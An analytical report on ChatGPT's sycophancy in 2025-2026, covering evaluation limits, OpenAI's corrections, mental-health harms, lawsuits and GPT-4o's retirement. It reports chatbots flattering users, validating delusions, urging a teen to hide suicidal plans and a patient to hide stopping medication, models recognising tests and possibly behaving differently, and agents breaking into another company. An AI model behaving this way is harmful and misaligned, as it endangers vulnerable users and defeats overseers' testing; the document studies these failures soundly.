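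The length of the test conversation also affects which model looks better. In the audit, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on the website, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent until near the end. A five-turn test would have favoured GPT-4o, yet a person sinking into a delusion needs more resistance as the conversation goes on. Even 20 turns is short compared with the conversations of people who exchange thousands of messages. The audit also used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which switch off memory, so it did not test whether a saved profile would have made either model more agreeable.

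Automated judges may favour models from their own family. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic relied heavily on its Claude models to summarise and score the results. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still showed fewer concerning behaviours related to sycophancy than Claude Opus 4, even though the set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Favouritism by the judge therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. But the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT's default model, because users had to choose o3.

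Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. In simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In six test environments built by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the figure was 41% or higher. OpenAI found that Astra still misbehaved less than Sol in the coding cases where neither model showed awareness, so awareness alone doesn't account for the improvement there. Test awareness could also distort sycophancy tests, though nobody has shown that it does. A user who praises their own bad poem and then demands an honest opinion is fairly easy to recognise as a test, and a model could learn to be frank with that user and flatter everyone else.

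### Praise, agreement and comfort

Open praise fell most clearly. OpenAI's figures and the audit both show a large drop, despite using different prompts and graders. Praise probably hadn't returned to GPT-4o's level by early 2026, since *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported in February that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. The article doesn't name the test, and a model could become noticeably more flattering and still score below GPT-4o.

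There is less sign of progress on agreement with false claims, which is evidently harder to train out of a model than compliments are. GPT-5 made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o, but a model that knows more facts may still abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In 2026, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models often adopted a user's wrong answer, and the audit found little extra pushback in GPT-5.

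Harmful validation of people in distress fell sharply in October 2025, then rose somewhat with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's tests show no steady trend after that until GPT-6 Astra, which improved on all three measures. The tests leave out many less serious cases, such as ordinary quarrels, hurt feelings and doubtful decisions, so a model that has learned to refer a delusional user to a doctor may still tell other users that they were right to be angry.

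## Whether embarrassment, harm or lawsuits drove the corrections

By late 2025, ChatGPT praised people less than it had in the spring and responded better to people in distress. OpenAI made these corrections under pressure from public mockery, growing evidence that ChatGPT was harming some users, and lawsuits. The order of events can rule out some causes, since a lawsuit filed in late August cannot have prompted the release of a model early that month. But it is much less useful for proving a cause, because OpenAI may have spent six months preparing a safeguard that it announced a month after a lawsuit.

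### Why HH went and GG stayed

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, but GG, the March version that replaced it, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the versions that Altman called "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback.

Visibility may explain the difference. HH flattered everyone, in words that made good screenshots, and people competed to get it to praise something stupid. GG's worst conversations took place in private, often with people who enjoyed them. Severity may also explain it, because HH probably flattered more strongly, which gave OpenAI a better reason to act. Comparing the two models cannot separate these explanations, since HH was both more visible and probably more sycophantic.

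Severity looks different if it means total harm, the daily rate of harm multiplied by the number of days. HH was live for about five days, and GG for about 100 between the rollback and August. If the two models had similar audiences, HH would have had to do 20 times as much harm per day to match GG's total over those periods. Nobody has measured either rate. Still, a company that cared only about total harm would have had good reason to worry about GG, the model it was keeping.

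OpenAI had also received a warning before HH existed. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders got many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails "got it on our radar", but they did not prompt any action as fast as the April rollback.

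But the people who wrote these emails were not complaining, and OpenAI had little idea how many such conversations there were. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The harm was therefore hard to see both inside and outside the company. A company that acts on what it notices can seem to respond only to embarrassment, because mockery on X is much easier to notice than a user's delusions.

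The rival explanation, that OpenAI kept GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding, is plausible. But OpenAI had advertised better science and mathematics in HH too, and gave those up. The gains can explain the different treatment only if GG's were larger or its flattery did less harm, and OpenAI has published no figures for either. It also had no finished test for sycophancy, so it could not easily have checked how much returning to an older version would reduce it.

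The speed of a correction also depended on what fix was available. OpenAI could replace HH in about 24 hours because a recent version was ready. Making a model that kept GG's abilities but flattered less required new training, which takes far longer no matter how worried a company is. Public ridicule is still the most likely reason OpenAI moved so fast in April, and GG's abilities gave it a good reason not to roll back further.

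### The evidence of harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In one case, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, a victim-support group called the Human Line Project has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o.

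Reporters and campaigners looked for or heard about these cases, so the cases don't show how common such crises are. Their number also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year regardless of the software they used (an invented rate), 500 million users would have 50,000 such episodes a year, or about 12,500 in three months. Fifty cases could easily be coincidence. ChatGPT's replies to these people are better evidence than the number of cases, because a reply that confirms a delusion could plausibly make it worse.

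After OpenAI released GPT-5, a team under Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

The estimates show that even a rare problem affects many people at this scale, but they provide little evidence about HH or GG because the team made them after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. They also don't distinguish people ChatGPT made ill from people who were already ill and talked to it about their beliefs.

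Counting something this rare is difficult too. If p is the true share of affected users, s the share of them that a detector catches, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then

measured share = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.04% of users are affected, and that the detector catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else. The measured share is then 0.03% + 0.04% = 0.07%, and more than half of the flagged users are unaffected. If the detector instead made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the same measured share would imply a true share of 0.14%. A measured 0.07% could therefore mean 320,000 affected people or more than a million.

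Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range suggests how many people might react badly to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0.07%, because most people who are prone to delusions don't have them at any given moment.

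### Before the first death lawsuit

OpenAI was working on these problems before the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued it late in August 2025, so the suit cannot have caused that earlier work. In June, Heidecke gave a talk inside the company about making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Some colleagues told him afterwards about relatives or friends who had been through something similar. In early August, OpenAI announced its break reminders and released GPT-5.

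Embarrassment remains a possible cause of the corrections. OpenAI accelerated its work on sycophancy tests after HH and used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5. If the mockery in April sped up that work, it may have helped GG's vulnerable users more than the emails in March did.

By summer, harm and embarrassment were also becoming hard to tell apart, because a manager who read a public report about a harmed user could worry about both that person and the company's reputation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI pieced the problem together from HH, its study with MIT, and emails and online reports about users' troubling conversations. The Decoder says that reports of psychotic episodes were already public when OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August.

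### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine was 16 when he began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, and he died the next month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death. OpenAI replied, according to Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit*, that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

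Adam died before OpenAI launched HH, the update it later rolled back. *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026), a Lawdragon profile that Edelson's firm republished, places his death a little under three weeks before OpenAI's statement on the rollback. The lawsuit over his death, the best-known one about ChatGPT, therefore concerns versions that OpenAI had not withdrawn, and the rollback of HH does not address it.

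By mid-November 2025, seven more cases had joined the first. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion of 14 November to bring all eight together. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and in four of those the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately encouraging suicide. Early in 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court took up the growing group as coordinated proceedings. The Volokh Conspiracy counts 12 cases, while The Decoder, following The Wall Street Journal, counts 13. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that there were about two dozen by 24 July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

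Sycophancy is central to these cases. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design", which National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains as a claim about how OpenAI built it. On this view, a system optimised to please and validate people will predictably reinforce some users' delusions or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has admitted that HH flattered users, but to win on this theory a family would also have to connect the flattery to OpenAI's choices, and those choices to a particular person's injury. HH's success in A/B testing might help a family link the flattery to OpenAI's choices, but it is not evidence about the injury of someone who never used HH.

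OpenAI also disputes that product liability law applies. That law covers products, not services, and OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". According to National Law Review, this could decide the cases if the court agrees. A federal court let similar design claims go ahead against Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot. But that case settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes, so it offers the families only limited help.

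State governments acted later and rely mainly on consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of selling "a tool that feigns human compassion". It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature reinforces whatever people share and draws them "further and further into engagement". Florida's lawyers claim personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements, and make every other allegation on "information and belief".

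PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida cites OpenAI's own April 2025 statement admitting that GPT-4o's answers had become overly supportive. The statement is good evidence that the model flattered people, but weak evidence that OpenAI wanted it to, since the company was describing a mistake. PPC Land also mentions a newspaper analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told people "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Nobody can tell how much of that was sycophancy without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

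On 12 June, 42 state attorneys general, led by New York's Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI. They demanded records on sycophancy, user engagement and retention, advertising, health data and the treatment of minors, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively. The subpoena does not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing, but it could matter more to the dispute over the rollback than any of the complaints, because the records on sycophancy and retention might include the results of the HH test. The attorneys general have not published what they received.

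On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is making unfounded claims of safety, and that the states treat the sycophancy of some models, and ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to raise engagement and build dependency. In a news release quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, Idaho's attorney general called ChatGPT "designed to be overly agreeable".

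The states' charge about engagement is close to the incentive explanation of the rollback, but they have not yet had to prove it. OpenAI responded by pointing to the protections it has built for children and said it would keep improving them, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*. This response addresses the charge that ChatGPT is unsafe for children better than the charge about engagement.

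Other official action had less to do with flattery. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* mentions an inquiry into AI companions, covering OpenAI and other companies, that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, opened in September 2025. California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, is about the testing of dangerous models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face that July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". That criticism could also apply to HH, but the state's case doesn't depend on that update.

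The rulings so far have been about procedure. The order to coordinate the San Francisco cases did not address their merits. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI had argued that a parallel state court case over the mother's death made this one redundant. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg found the claims different enough for both cases to continue. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, which covered the San Francisco cases on 1 December 2026, still presented OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

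### Corrections set against the lawsuits

| Period | Public or legal pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Strange emails from users to Altman and other leaders | Asked staff to look into them |
| Late April 2025 | Mockery of HH on X and Reddit | Changed the system prompt, then restored GG |
| June to early August 2025 | Reports of delusions among users | Worked on safety for vulnerable users, announced break reminders, released GPT-5 |
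| Late August to October 2025 | Raine lawsuit; federal inquiry into AI companions | Admitted that safeguards could weaken in long conversations; updated GPT-5 to recognise distress |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits in the motion to coordinate | Added tests on delusion and emotional dependence to its standard review, with GPT-5.1 |
| January and February 2026 | More lawsuits; coordination in San Francisco | Announced GPT-4o's retirement, then carried it out |
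| June to August 2026 | Florida's lawsuit; subpoena by 42 attorneys general | Launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |

From late August 2025, nearly every correction followed some legal action, but the timing is weak evidence that legal action drove the corrections. Suits and inquiries arrived every few months, so a change made on a randomly chosen day would usually have come within three months of one.

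A better test of a lawsuit's influence is whether the correction addresses what the plaintiff complained about. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in moments of crisis. By late November, OpenAI was searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and parents could get alerts if their children revealed plans to hurt themselves. The alerts closely fit the Raines' case, in which a chatbot had discouraged a boy from talking to his family. Jokes about a "soggy cereal cafe" are unlikely to have prompted them. So the lawsuit probably influenced these safeguards, or at least their timing, though a team worried about teenagers might have thought of them anyway.

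The subpoena, which covered the treatment of minors, cannot have been the original reason for the teenagers' version. OpenAI launched that version in August 2026, two months after the subpoena, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported plans for a more restrictive model for teenagers in November 2025. Arab News notes that everything in the eight states' lawsuits may predate the teenagers' version. The states replied that it was far from clear that ChatGPT had become less dangerous, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

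Most of these safeguards deal with crises and children. Alerting a parent doesn't help an adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly told to leave a job, and nobody is likely to sue over undeserved praise for a poem. If lawsuits became the main reason for OpenAI's corrections, they would push the company towards preventing the injuries people sue over, which are only some of the effects of sycophancy.

Legal pressure did not make OpenAI uniformly cautious. In October 2025, while the Raine suit was pending, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and announced plans for a friendlier ChatGPT. If OpenAI had been driven mainly by fear of lawsuits, it would probably have waited for better evidence that the problems were under control.

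### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users in August 2025 after they protested. Altman knew by October that this was risky. In a livestreamed question session described by The Decoder, he called GPT-4o a model "that some users really love" and said it had harmed others, but he promised to keep it available to paying adults. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February.

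OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because of low use. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* that the company said retiring models let it focus on the ones most people use. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings: they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move people to safer models.

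Both can be true. Let n be the number of people using an old model, b what each of them is worth to the company, h the expected cost per person of harm, including lawsuits, and F the fixed cost of keeping the model running. The company gains by keeping the model as long as

n(b − h) > F

A model with few users may provide too little total benefit to justify keeping it, even if it harms nobody. If a model does its average user more harm than good, it isn't worth keeping however popular it is. OpenAI's public explanation was low use, and the reported internal one was harm.

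OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o. None of these three was at the centre of the lawsuits, so low use must have been enough reason to drop at least some old models. But low use does not explain why Altman's promise lasted barely three months or, if The Wall Street Journal's account is accurate, what officials said in the meetings. During those three months, the number of lawsuits involving GPT-4o grew from one, the Raine case, to nearly a dozen. Newer models also gained a friendly setting, which made GPT-4o easier to replace.

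One of those lawsuits, filed in January 2026, concerns the decision to bring GPT-4o back. Austin Gordon, 40, had stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 arrived because he was frustrated by the new model's lack of warmth. After GPT-4o returned, it told him that it too had "felt the break" and that GPT-5 did not love him as it did, according to transcripts his family included in the suit. He later killed himself. If the family's account is right, OpenAI's decision to restore the model in response to its fans contributed to a vulnerable man's death. OpenAI has not been found liable, and transcripts selected by the family cannot establish what caused his death.

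OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement one day before the court hearing on whether to coordinate the San Francisco cases. The hearing date had been public since December, so OpenAI's managers could have had it in mind, but nothing published connects the two. The company did not treat the retirement as an emergency. It gave GPT-4o users two weeks' notice, whereas HH disappeared about a day after the rollback began. Some users had come to depend on GPT-4o, and an abrupt end might have hurt them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and called its removal "evil".

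Waiting to remove GPT-4o had risks too. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February, the day before GPT-4o left the consumer app. Her parents allege that the model drew up a plan for her to stop her medication, urged her to keep it from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Nobody has proved these claims in court. They closely resemble the most alarming reports about HH, in which ChatGPT congratulated people on giving up their medication, but they concern a version of GPT-4o in use more than nine months after the rollback.

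OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. It gave a similar answer in May 2026 to the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about drugs. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying the version he used is no longer available. Whatever its reason for retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI made the retirement part of its defence. The answer may reassure current users, but it does not address whether the company should have acted sooner.

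Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after GPT-4o's retirement. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT led him over three months from Stoic philosophy into nihilism, and alerted nobody when he asked on 30 March about ending his life. Their main complaint is that it reinforced dark ideas and failed to intervene; flattery is at most a small part of it. If they are right, OpenAI's newer models and later safeguards still failed in the kind of case the safeguards were meant to catch.
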